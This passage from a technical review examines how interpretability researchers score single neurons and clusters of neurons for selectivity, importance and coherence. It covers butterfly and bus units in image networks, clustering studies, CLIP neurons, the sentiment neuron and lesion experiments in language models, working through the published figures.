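As with the airplane unit, most of the images that make this unit fire are false alarms because the class is rare. Monarch butterflies appear in only 1,241 of the 721,536 test images (0.17%). Even a detector that fired on 95% of the butterflies and only 5% of the other images would raise 36,015 false alarms for 1,179 hits, so 97% of the images it flagged would show something else.

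The figure of over 99% also conflicts with the paper's other numbers. Since 72 butterflies do not activate the unit, at most 1,169 can be above the threshold, a hit rate of 1,169/1,241 = 0.942. An informedness of 0.82 then limits the false-alarm rate to 0.942 − 0.82 = 0.122, which is about 87,900 of the 720,295 other images. The share of firing images that are not butterflies is therefore at most

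87,900 / (87,900 + 1,169) = 98.7%

A lower hit rate would make this share smaller, because the false-alarm rate would have to fall by the same amount to keep the informedness at 0.82.

The manuscript that *Vision Research* accepted in 2020 still contains the higher figure. It gives the same figure for the unit with the highest informedness in the study (0.91), which also responds to Monarch butterflies. Even if that unit fired on every butterfly, its false-alarm rate could be at most 0.09, and false alarms could make up at most 98.1% of the images that make it fire. A share just over 99% would be right for all the images that activate fc6.1199 even slightly, which number about 125,000 and include the 1,169 butterflies. That unit's error might therefore come from using a threshold of zero.

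Correcting 99% to 98.7% changes little. The larger problem is that the share depends on the mix of test images. The next table keeps the unit's hit rate at 0.942 and its false-alarm rate at 0.122, the worst case that the published numbers allow, and changes only how common butterflies are:

| Butterflies in the test set | Firing images that are not butterflies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 54% |
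| 1% | 93% |
| 0.17% | 98.7% |

A researcher could describe the same unit as right nine times out of ten or wrong 98 times out of 100. Raising the threshold until only the top 60 images make the unit fire leaves just one false alarm, but the unit then misses 95% of the butterflies.

### A strict test of the output units

The output units help check the strictest measures, because each is trained to detect a class. In the 2019 paper, Gale and colleagues found that these units averaged only about 5% on recall at perfect precision. The "goldfinch" unit, one of the highest-scoring, reached 8.4%. The best hidden unit in AlexNet scored 8%, which the 2020 paper treats as too low for an object detector.

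Yet the network classified every one of these goldfinch images correctly. It classifies a photograph by comparing the activations of all the output units on that photograph, while recall at perfect precision compares one unit's activations across photographs. Suppose the goldfinch unit has an activation of 20 on a photograph of a goldfinch, and no other output unit exceeds 12. On a photograph of a robin, the goldfinch unit has an activation of 22 and the robin unit has 30. The network classifies both photographs correctly, even though the goldfinch unit is more active on the robin.

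A final step called softmax makes this comparison explicit by turning the output activations into probabilities. After softmax, the average score rose from about 5% to about 80%. A low recall at perfect precision is therefore weak evidence that a unit is not a detector. The measure still distinguishes typical units, since the average in each hidden layer was below 0.25%. The 2019 paper itself calls this measure and localist selectivity too strict or too narrow.

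### Naming the synthesized images

The team also tested whether people could name an object in images synthesized to excite a unit. They used a learned image generator to make 100 images for each unit and showed them together in a grid. The 333 participants judged 3,299 grids, and five or six people judged each one. They said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

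| Layer | Units for which at least 80% of viewers saw a common object | Of those, share where the name matched the most activating image |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output | 59.3% | 95% |

Few hidden units produced images of a recognizable object, and the names people gave often did not match the photographs that activated the unit. The 34% in the last column is very imprecise for the convolutional layer, because 4.3% is only 11 units. People saw dogs in the images for one of these units, and its most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

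The test measures whether a unit's images show a nameable object, which is narrower than coherence. Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responded perfectly to fur would fail. Even output units, whose classes are known, failed 41% of the time. Every participant judged that the images for the "toy store" output had no object in common, perhaps because toy stores are cluttered scenes. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments had an easier task, since they could pick the more activating photograph without naming an object.

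### The bus units

To see whether the results held beyond AlexNet, Gale and colleagues turned to units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". They tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which belonged to one of three bus classes. For each network, the unit with the highest IoU that they plotted had these scores:

| Network and training images | IoU with "bus" | Buses among the 100 strongest images | Class selectivity index |
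|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 0.17 | 27 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 53 | 0.82 |

All three units fired on at least 99% of the buses, but they also fired on 82%, 91% and 49% of the other images. According to the paper, this is low selectivity and does not justify the label "detector".

On average, only 0.3 of 100 randomly chosen images would show a bus, so the 53 among the VGG-16 unit's 100 strongest images are about 180 times as many as expected by chance. The unit clearly carries information about buses. The first GoogLeNet unit is a much worse case, since none of its 100 strongest images show a bus.

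The full results for these networks are mixed on whether units with a higher IoU have more buses in their top 100. Among the seven bus units in VGG-16, they generally did. But in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, a unit with an IoU of only 0.08 had 58 buses, while the unit with the highest IoU had none.

Some disagreement is expected because Network Dissection measures where a unit responds within the Broden images, while Gale and colleagues checked which ImageNet photographs activate it most. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene containing a bus may count as a false alarm. But this applies to every unit in the network, so it probably doesn't explain why the unit with the highest IoU did so much worse than others on the same photographs.

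### Object detectors or feature detectors

Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably count as an object detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The second condition could compare either rates or numbers of images. If it compares rates, fc6.1199 passes easily, with a hit rate of at least 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.122. If it compares numbers of images, the condition is much stricter. With a hit rate of 90%, the unit could fire on no more than about one in 645 of the other images.

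Comparing numbers is a demanding standard but not an arbitrary one. AlexNet has to pick one class out of a thousand, so rarity is part of its task. Anyone who used fc6.1199 alone to find butterflies in this collection would either miss most of them or get many false alarms. In that sense, the paper is right that the unit is not a butterfly detector.

But the network doesn't use the unit alone. At the rates in the table above, the unit is 7.7 times as likely to fire on a butterfly as on another image. Before any unit fires, the odds that an image shows a butterfly are about 1 to 580. If four such units fired, and their errors were independent, the odds would become 7.7⁴/580, or about 6 to 1. Real units' errors are probably not independent, so the network would need more than four, but this is how it could recognize butterflies reliably from units that are individually poor at it.

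This fits the paper's other reading of the results, that some units respond to unknown features that are more common in one class than in others. For instance, a unit for orange and black patterns would respond strongly to many Monarch butterflies, but not to those with folded or hidden wings, and it would also respond to some other things. Its false alarms for "butterfly" could be correct responses to the pattern. To test this, researchers would have to look at what the non-butterflies above the threshold have in common.

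The feature reading seems more plausible for fc6.1199 because it explains both the high precision and the missed butterflies. It is also consistent with the lesion experiments by Zhou and colleagues, which Gale and colleagues cite as evidence that selective units matter more to their own classes than to others. Gale and colleagues did no lesion experiments in their study, so it provides no direct evidence about importance. MIT CSAIL, where the Network Dissection team worked, is also cautious and on its project page calls the interpretable units found so far "just a hint" that networks may not be completely opaque.

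### Later comparisons of measures

Later work has looked for measures that avoid these problems. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 measures of how well a label describes a unit. The researchers tested whether each measure gives a lower score when the label becomes too narrow or too broad. They made a label too narrow by removing it from a random half of the images that had it, and too broad by adding it to images where it did not belong.

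Only five measures passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Measures that use only the most activating images failed. For example, if all of a unit's top images show pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues call such measures "recall", although they correspond to what Gale and colleagues call precision.

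Maximum informedness avoids the distortion from base rates, but when a class is rare, it barely changes if the label covers only some of what the unit responds to. If researchers removed the label from a random half of the Monarch butterflies, fc6.1199 would still fire on about 94% of those that kept it. The unlabeled half would add only about 600 false alarms to the existing 87,900. Informedness would therefore stay at about 0.82, while the IoU would fall by half.

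IoU passed both tests, but this doesn't show that every label from Network Dissection is right. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as necessary for a reliable measure, not sufficient. A measure can also rank the right label above the wrong ones and still give it a low score. With the top 60 images as its responses, fc6.1199 has an IoU of 59/1,242 = 0.048 with the class "Monarch butterfly", counted in whole images. The unit's precision is 0.98, but its IoU is low because 1,182 butterfly images fall outside the top 60.

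Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, address the problem of the maypole and chainsaw unit by making concepts compete. They studied TabPFN, a model for data in tables, on hospital records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each code, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by mutual information and turned the ranks into a score:

surprisal = −ln(share of neurons with at least as much information about the code)

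A neuron's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes, so no neuron can score above 0.5 for two codes. The highest reported selectivity, 0.73, belongs to a neuron with a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations, meaning it ranked fifth among the 2,304 neurons for that code. The best pairs of neuron and code were statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks, and none of the neurons in these pairs came close to being a grandmother cell. One weakness is that surprisal depends only on rank, so the top-ranked neuron for a code gets the maximum surprisal even if it carries very little information about that code.

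*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model judges hazards, combines several measures of how neurons respond to an emotion. These include the difference between a neuron's mean responses to that emotion and to neutral inputs, and how often the neuron is among the most active 1% of its layer. The study ranks neurons on each measure, and a neuron missing from one measure's list of candidates gets the worst possible rank on that measure. This makes a quirk of a single measure less likely to decide the result.

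In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) used lesions to test whether four measures of face selectivity identify the units that matter in a network trained to recognize both faces and objects. At single positions in feature maps, a ratio index similar to that of Morcos and colleagues labelled up to 20% of neurons face-selective, while the other three measures labelled at most 3%. For whole channels, d-prime, which compares the gap between two mean responses with the spread of the responses, labelled the most, up to 35%.

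Despite its flaws, the kind of ratio index that Gale and colleagues criticized matched the ranking of channels by lesion damage better than three statistical alternatives did, at least for faces in this network. Still, its correlation with that ranking was only 0.29 in absolute value. Lado and Dobs also trained a simple classifier to identify people from the activations of 96 channels chosen by each measure. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four sets, so measures that disagree about individual channels can still select groups with similar information about faces.

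## Scoring groups of neurons for importance and coherence

It may be better to measure groups of neurons than single neurons, especially if a network spreads one task over many of them. Hod and colleagues, who proposed the terms importance and coherence, divided networks into clusters of neurons and applied lesions and feature visualization to each cluster. Some clusters were much more important than random groups of neurons. In most networks, a single image could activate a cluster's neurons together unusually strongly, but the clusters were rarely specific to a class.

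The team started by imagining a perfectly modular network. Each subtask is necessary for the overall task, only one group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. Removing the group would harm performance, because no other group could take over, and all its neurons would respond to features relevant to the subtask. Importance and coherence are proxies for these properties that a computer can measure without anyone having to work out what each group does.

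### Dividing a network into clusters

The team treated each network as a graph, with neurons (or channels) as points and connections of different strengths between them. They measured connection strength either by the absolute size of the weights between two neurons in adjacent layers, which requires no data, or by the squared correlation between two neurons' activations across a set of images.

An algorithm called spectral clustering then looks for clusters with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. It approximately minimizes the normalized cut:

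n-cut = ½ Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X)

The sum is over clusters. W(X, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster X, and vol(X) adds up the strengths of all the connections of each neuron in X. Suppose neurons A and C are in one layer and B and D are in the next. A–B and C–D have strength 9, C–B has strength 1, and there are no other connections. If the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}, only C–B crosses between them. Each cluster has a volume of 19, so the normalized cut is ½(1/19 + 1/19), or about 0.05. If the clusters are {A, C} and {B, D}, every connection crosses and the normalized cut is 1.

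Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They clustered either the whole network or each layer together with its neighbouring layers. When a cluster spanned several layers, they analysed its neurons in each layer as a separate group, because different layers respond to different kinds of features.

They illustrated the method on a task with two obvious parts. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In the first layer, almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups of neurons showed a weaker preference. Clustering can therefore find a sensible division of labour where one exists, at least in a small network.

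### Four scores for a cluster

A cluster's importance score is the drop in accuracy on test images after lesioning the whole cluster. Lesioning neurons together partly avoids the redundancy problem of single-unit lesions, if the algorithm puts neurons that carry the same information in the same cluster.

Two of the three coherence scores concern classes. One of these, the class range, is the largest drop in accuracy for any class minus the smallest. A lesion that lowers accuracy by 30 points on cats and 2 points on every other class has a range of 28, while one that lowers accuracy by 20 points on every class has a range of 0.

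For the other two scores, the team synthesized an image that activates the cluster's neurons as strongly as possible. The visualization score is the neurons' total activation on this image. It should be high if the neurons respond to related features, since one image can then activate them all.

The output entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities across the classes for the same image. With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 if the network gives each class a probability of 10%, but only 0.50 if it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. A low entropy suggests that the cluster's neurons work together for one class.

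The class range depends on both how specific a lesion's damage is and how large it is. A lesion that lowers accuracy by 2 points on cats and doesn't affect any other class is perfectly specific but has a range of only 2, while a lesion that lowers accuracy by between 5 and 25 points on every class has a range of 20.

The visualization score adds up the absolute values of the neurons' weighted sums before the ReLU, so it ignores their signs. Two neurons with sums of 5 and −5 contribute 10, even though the ReLU turns the second neuron off. A high score therefore means that one image can strongly affect all the neurons, though it may not excite them all.

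### Comparison with 19 random groups

Removing a cluster of 50 neurons will usually do more damage than removing a cluster of 5, and a lesion of the same size may do more damage in one layer than in another. Hod and colleagues therefore compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They left out clusters with only one neuron and clusters that filled a layer.

The comparison gives each cluster a percentile, with low values for high importance or coherence. If a cluster does more damage than all 19 random groups, its percentile is 0.5/20 = 0.025. If one random group does more damage, it is 1.5/20 = 0.075, and so on up to 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of all n clusters:

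F = −(1/n) Σ ln(percentile)

If the clusters were no different from random groups, all 20 percentiles would be equally likely and F would average 0.98. The highest possible value of F is −ln(0.025) = 3.69. For the smaller networks, the team averaged F over five copies trained the same way.

VGG-16 was the only network trained on ImageNet to which the team applied all four scores. It had these Fisher statistics:

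| Basis for the clusters | Accuracy drop | Class range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.19 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 2.15 | 0.56 | 1.90 | 1.06 |
| Activations, whole network | 1.89 | 0.63 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| Activations, layer by layer | 1.66 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.98 |

The F of 2.54 in the first row is far above chance. For example, F would have this value if about 58% of the clusters did more damage than all 19 of their random groups and the rest were no different from random groups. The statistics for the visualization score are also clearly above chance, but those for output entropy are not. The class range is below chance, so lesioning these clusters spread the damage more evenly over the classes than lesioning random groups did.

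The other networks gave similar results. For the accuracy drop, F was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method. For the visualization score, it was significant in 15, and the five exceptions included all four results for a small convolutional network. For the class range, it was significant in only two. Using 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 changed few of the conclusions.

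Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters are coherent with respect to input features but not classes. The best evidence that they are not coherent with respect to classes comes from VGG-16, where lesioning the clusters did more damage than lesioning random groups but still produced a narrower class range. In some of the other networks, a narrow class range could mean only that lesioning most clusters did little damage.

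The entropy results are weaker evidence, because a cluster could detect something that several related classes share. If a cluster detected dogs in general, its image might lead the network to split its probability evenly among 100 breeds. The entropy would then be ln(100) = 4.6, not far from the maximum of 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

Other networks contain category-specific groups, such as the face-selective units that AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed. They chose those units for their selectivity, however, while Hod and colleagues grouped neurons by weights or correlations, without class labels. The low class range therefore shows only that this kind of clustering doesn't tend to find class-specific groups in VGG-16, which may still have them.

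### When the Fisher statistic and the average disagree

The Fisher statistic can be high even if only half of the clusters are important. Suppose a network has four clusters with percentiles of 0.025, 0.025, 0.925 and 0.925. Lesioning either of the first two does more damage than lesioning any of its 19 random groups, while lesioning either of the other two does less damage than lesioning 18 of its 19. F is (3.69 + 3.69 + 0.08 + 0.08)/4 = 1.88, almost twice the chance value. It is this high because the logarithm gives low percentiles more weight than high ones. Compared with a percentile of 0.5, a percentile of 0.025 adds 3.0 to the sum, while 0.975 subtracts only 0.7.

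The team therefore also calculated an average effect. If x is a cluster's score and μ is the mean score of its random groups, the effect is

effect = 2x / (x + μ)

The effect on accuracy runs from 0 to 2, and equals 1 if the cluster matches the average random group. For the weight-based, network-wide clusters in VGG-16, the average effect was 1.21, or about 1.5 times the damage of a random group. But in 13 of the 20 combinations, the average effect was below 1, even though the Fisher statistic was nearly always significant. In the CIFAR-10 network, the same kind of clustering gave a Fisher statistic of 1.50 and an average effect of 0.68.

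Hod and colleagues count such cases as positive results because the clustering has found some important groups, even if the typical cluster is unimportant. This is reasonable if the aim is to find groups worth studying further, but such results would not support a claim that the whole network consists of important modules.

An average effect above 1 is also harder to reach than it looks, because the formula limits how much a very damaging lesion can count. Suppose lesioning four clusters lowers accuracy by 0, 0, 0 and 4 points, and lesioning random groups lowers it by 1 point on average. The clusters also lower accuracy by 1 point on average, but their effects are 0, 0, 0 and 1.6, which average only 0.4. Even random groups would tend to average less than 1 if a few lesions caused most of the damage. The averages below 1 are therefore weak evidence that clusters do less damage than random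 groups, while an average of 1.21 is quite strong evidence that they do more.

Both summaries treat importance and coherence separately. A network could score well on both because half of its clusters are important and the other half are coherent. To show that a network has modules in the team's sense, researchers would have to check whether the same clusters are both important and coherent.

### Clusters that are easy to excite together

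The visualization score may be partly circular for clusters based on activations. If the algorithm groups neurons because their activations rise and fall together, it is no surprise that one image can strongly affect them all. Weight-based clusters are a useful comparison, because the algorithm never sees an activation when it forms them. The Fisher statistics for the visualization score were as follows:

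| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, layer by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 2.34 | 2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 | 2.23 | 1.87 | 2.01 |

In the CIFAR-10 network, activation-based clusters scored much higher than weight-based ones, with average effects of 1.33 and 1.38 compared with 0.87 and 1.01, so circularity probably matters in this network. The higher scores mean that an image could activate those clusters about twice as strongly as random groups. In the ImageNet networks, the two kinds of cluster scored about the same, so circularity can't explain the whole result, although the average effects for weight-based clusters were modest, at 1.04 to 1.10.

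Weight-based clusters could also score highly because their neurons have large incoming weights, rather than because they share features. The visualization score is a raw total, so such neurons can reach high values whatever they respond to. Random groups match a cluster in layer and number of neurons but not in the size of their weights. If clustering tends to put neurons with large weights together, some clusters will outscore their random groups even if their neurons have little in common.

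Dividing the score by the total that the neurons reach when each has its own image would remove this advantage. Suppose two neurons reach 10 each with separate images and a total of 18 with one shared image, which is 90% of their maximum. Two neurons with larger weights might reach 100 each with separate images but a total of only 120 with a shared one, which is 60%. The raw score ranks the second pair higher, although the first pair is more coherent.

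Redundancy also complicates the interpretation, because a cluster of neurons that behave almost identically is coherent but may be no more informative than a single neuron. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits and clustered the units in each hidden layer. Dropout made the clusters much more distinct, because groups of units came to behave like near-copies of each other. They had expected it to make the clusters less distinct by spreading each function over many units. The CIFAR-10 network that Hod and colleagues studied was also trained with dropout, which may help explain why the neurons in its activation-based clusters were so easy to activate together.

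### Shared inputs and shared effects

Lange and colleagues also asked whether units that respond to similar inputs have similar effects on the network's output. They used eight measures of similarity. Four compare what the units respond to, such as whether their activations vary together across images. The other four compare how the units affect the output, such as whether small changes in their activations have similar effects on it.

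Clustering units by their inputs can give completely different clusters from clustering them by their effects. Suppose two units both respond to fur, but one raises the score for cats and the other raises the score for dogs. Clustering by inputs would group them together, while clustering by effects would separate them. A third unit that responds to whiskers and raises the score for cats would share an effect with the first unit but not an input.

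Lange and colleagues found good agreement among the measures based on inputs and among those based on effects, but little agreement between the two families. Training reduced the difference only slightly. The networks were small and the task was simple, so the disagreement could be larger or smaller in larger networks or on harder tasks.

This makes it harder to find one way of grouping neurons that produces both importance and coherence. Neurons clustered by correlated activations share inputs, so the cluster is more likely to be coherent, but its neurons may affect the output in unrelated ways. If they do, lesioning the cluster would remove several functions at once. That could do a lot of damage without removing any one recognizable subtask, which would fit the combination of high importance and low class range in VGG-16.

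Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), however, describe pretrained models as "highly unclusterable" in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, so they added a term to the training loss that discourages interaction between clusters. The resulting clusters learned different, smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes.

The two findings are compatible, because Hod and colleagues compared clusters only with random groups. A cluster can be more important than a random group and still be too connected to the rest of the network to study separately. The trained clusters are probably easier to study, but they show what a network can learn under that loss, not how an ordinary network is organized.

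*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) starts from a particular image instead of dividing up the whole network. It uses two scores to decide which neurons to connect and builds several circuits, each of which should encode one concept relevant to the image. Comparing a circuit with random, equally sized sets of neurons from the same layers would test whether the circuit's effect depends on its particular neurons.

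### One score for ten CLIP neurons

Hod and colleagues keep importance and coherence separate. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, instead combines several properties of a single neuron into one number. It covers ten neurons (whole channels) in one late layer of a CLIP model, each matched to a concept such as "fire" or "sailboat". The composite is the plain average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

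- Selectivity estimates how often a random image of the concept activates the neuron more than a random other image does.
- Causal impact measures how much the model's final description of an image, a list of 640 numbers, changes when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- Robustness measures how close the neuron's average activation stays to its usual level when images of the concept are noisy, scrambled or deliberately altered, as long as people can still recognize the concept.
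- Human recognition is the share of images on which people name the concept, among images of it that strongly activate the neuron and synthetic images optimized for the neuron.

Six of the ten neurons show how different the profiles can be:

| Concept | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human recognition | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
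| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

Selectivity is at least 0.999 for all ten neurons, so it adds about 0.25 to every composite and doesn't distinguish them. It could hardly have varied much, because Bocini chose the neurons for their high selectivity, yet he presents the result as evidence that selectivity alone hides differences between neurons. The scale reduces the variation further because it flattens out near 1. If the average activations for the concept and for other images are 4 standard deviations apart, the score is already about 0.998, and doubling the gap adds only 0.002.

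The Trump and sailboat neurons have the same composite score, 0.533, even though changing the Trump neuron has about twice the causal impact and people recognize the sailboat images more often. The composite is therefore no help in choosing between them, whether the goal is to find neurons that affect the model or neurons that are easy to name.

Equal weights also don't give the four scores equal influence on the ranking. Human recognition varies most, so it largely determines which neurons rank highest. Across the ten neurons in the thesis's table, the correlation between human recognition and the composite is 0.86. The correlation between causal impact and the composite is about 0.01, so the composite barely predicts how much a neuron affects the model. For example, the fashion model neuron has the largest causal impact of the ten and the third-lowest composite.

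An average allows a neuron to score well even if it has no effect. A neuron with perfect selectivity, robustness and human recognition but no causal impact would have a composite score of 0.75, higher than any neuron in the study. A geometric mean would give it 0, which seems better for a score meant to identify neurons that are both understandable and relevant to what the model does.

Human recognition scores depend partly on how readily people name a concept, not only on the neuron. The "Australia" neuron scored only 0.328. Participants typed two nouns for each image, and someone who saw a beach would have little reason to type "Australia", even if the neuron responded reliably to Australian scenes. The synthetic images do depend on the neuron, so people's responses to them can still reveal something about it. People named Trump in about 65% of the noisy, scrambled or deliberately altered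 photographs but in none of the synthetic images, even though the synthetic images activated the neuron most.

Causal impact shows that the rest of the network responds to the neuron, but it is not quite importance either, because the 640 numbers can change without making the model worse at any task.

The thesis also claims that the other three scores together predict human recognition better than selectivity does. Their average has a correlation of 0.33 with human recognition, which is not significant for ten neurons (p = 0.35). Selectivity could not have predicted much because it is nearly constant in this sample. The thesis also reports a strong trade-off between causal impact and robustness (−0.76), but its table gives a rank correlation of about 0.02.

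Bocini recommends reporting the four scores alongside the composite, and the separate scores are the more useful part of his method. They show, for example, that the Arabic alphabet neuron is the most robust of the ten even though people rarely name its concept.

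## The sentiment neuron and single units in language models

The best-known unit in a network that processes text is the sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network stores a running summary of the text in 4,096 units. Although it was trained without sentiment labels, the value of one unit separated positive reviews from negative ones.

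A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. The team took this to suggest that one unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. When they fixed the unit's value at 1 while the network wrote new reviews, the reviews were positive, and when they fixed it at −1, the reviews were mostly negative. The unit therefore influences what the network writes.

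### Retraining without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment neuron. They used the network that Radford and colleagues had released and trained new classifiers on its units, with and without the sentiment neuron:

| Units used | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
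|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 points. On the Stanford data, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, too little to show that the unit does harm. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford data.

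The other 4,095 units therefore contain a good deal of information about sentiment. Radford and colleagues inferred the opposite because adding these units to the sentiment neuron brings only a small gain. But adding the sentiment neuron to the other units brings an equally small gain, as one would expect if both carry much the same information.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the network itself relies on the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input and retrained the classifier, so it could learn to use other units instead. They did not delete the unit from the network and check whether the network still generated coherent positive and negative reviews.

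Retraining can make a large difference, as Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, found with a translation model. They trained a classifier to predict the part of speech of English words from the model's units, and ranked the units by the weights the classifier gave them. With all units it was right 93.5% of the time. Then they kept only a tenth of the units, either with the classifier unchanged or with a retrained one:

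| Units kept | Same classifier, other units set to zero | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Lowest-ranked 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The original classifier had hardly used the lowest-ranked units, but a new one could extract most of the information it needed from them. A retrained classifier can therefore show whether information is available in a set of units without showing which units the original classifier used.

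Dalvi and colleagues also deleted units from the translation model itself, without retraining it, and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. They chose which units to delete using a second ranking, which put a unit near the top if separately trained models contained a unit with similar activations. Deleting the top 50 units, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while deleting the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5.

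Deleting units in order of how well they predicted parts of speech or word meanings did less damage than that, but more than deleting from the bottom of the second ranking. Units selective for linguistic properties therefore mattered to translation, but were not the most important ones. Random units would have been a fairer comparison than the bottom of the ranking, which is easy to beat.

Later language models seem to represent sentiment differently. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction in a model's activations captures most of how the model represents sentiment. This direction may mix many neurons. Intervening on it changed the models' behaviour.

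### Carrying the tools over to text

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. "Neuron" usually means a unit inside an MLP. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

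Researchers can lesion an MLP neuron in a language model as they would a neuron in an image classifier, by setting its activation to zero. Measuring its response is harder because the neuron has a separate activation for each token. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages these activations over a passage. Averaging can hide a brief response, since an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the other 99 gives the same average as a constant 0.1.

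To measure selectivity in language models, researchers replace image classes with labels for tokens or passages, such as "verb" or "football". The class selectivity index can exceed its intended maximum of 1 in many transformers, because their neurons can have negative activations. For example, if a neuron's mean activation is 2 on verbs and −1 on everything else, the index is (2 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 3. Positive and negative activations can also mean different things. Dalvi and colleagues show a unit with large positive values on present-tense verbs and large negative values on past-tense ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts every neuron as two features, one for each sign.

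Synthesizing an input is harder with text than with images, because words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can. Researchers usually collect the real words or passages that activate a neuron most instead. One unit in the translation model responded most to these ten words: August, July, January, September, October, presidential, April, May, February and December. It is more or less a month unit, although "presidential" doesn't fit. Like natural examples in vision, such lists leave out everything that activates the unit only moderately.

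Network Dissection's fixed list of concepts has no obvious counterpart for text, where a neuron might respond to a topic, a grammatical form or a closing bracket. Researchers instead have a language model describe each neuron, and then they test the description.

### Lesions in current language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) deleted neurons from six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts for 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. The prompts in each pair, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, differ slightly and have different correct answers.

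Deleting every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated each one's effect. They multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which here is the rate at which the model's preference for one answer changes with the activation. If the activation drops from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

For each task, they then took the 0.1% of neurons with the largest effects, replaced their activations with those from the other prompt, and tested the model on all the other tasks:

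| Domain of the deleted neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. This is a strong result because the comparison groups are better than random ones. They contain the same share of neurons, chosen by the same method, and the model demonstrably uses those neurons for something. Substituting activations from the other prompt can push the model towards the wrong answer, but substituting zeros or means gave similar results.

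The lesions do not show that any single neuron matters or responds to one recognizable thing. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than any of these models, 0.1% of the neurons would be about 460.

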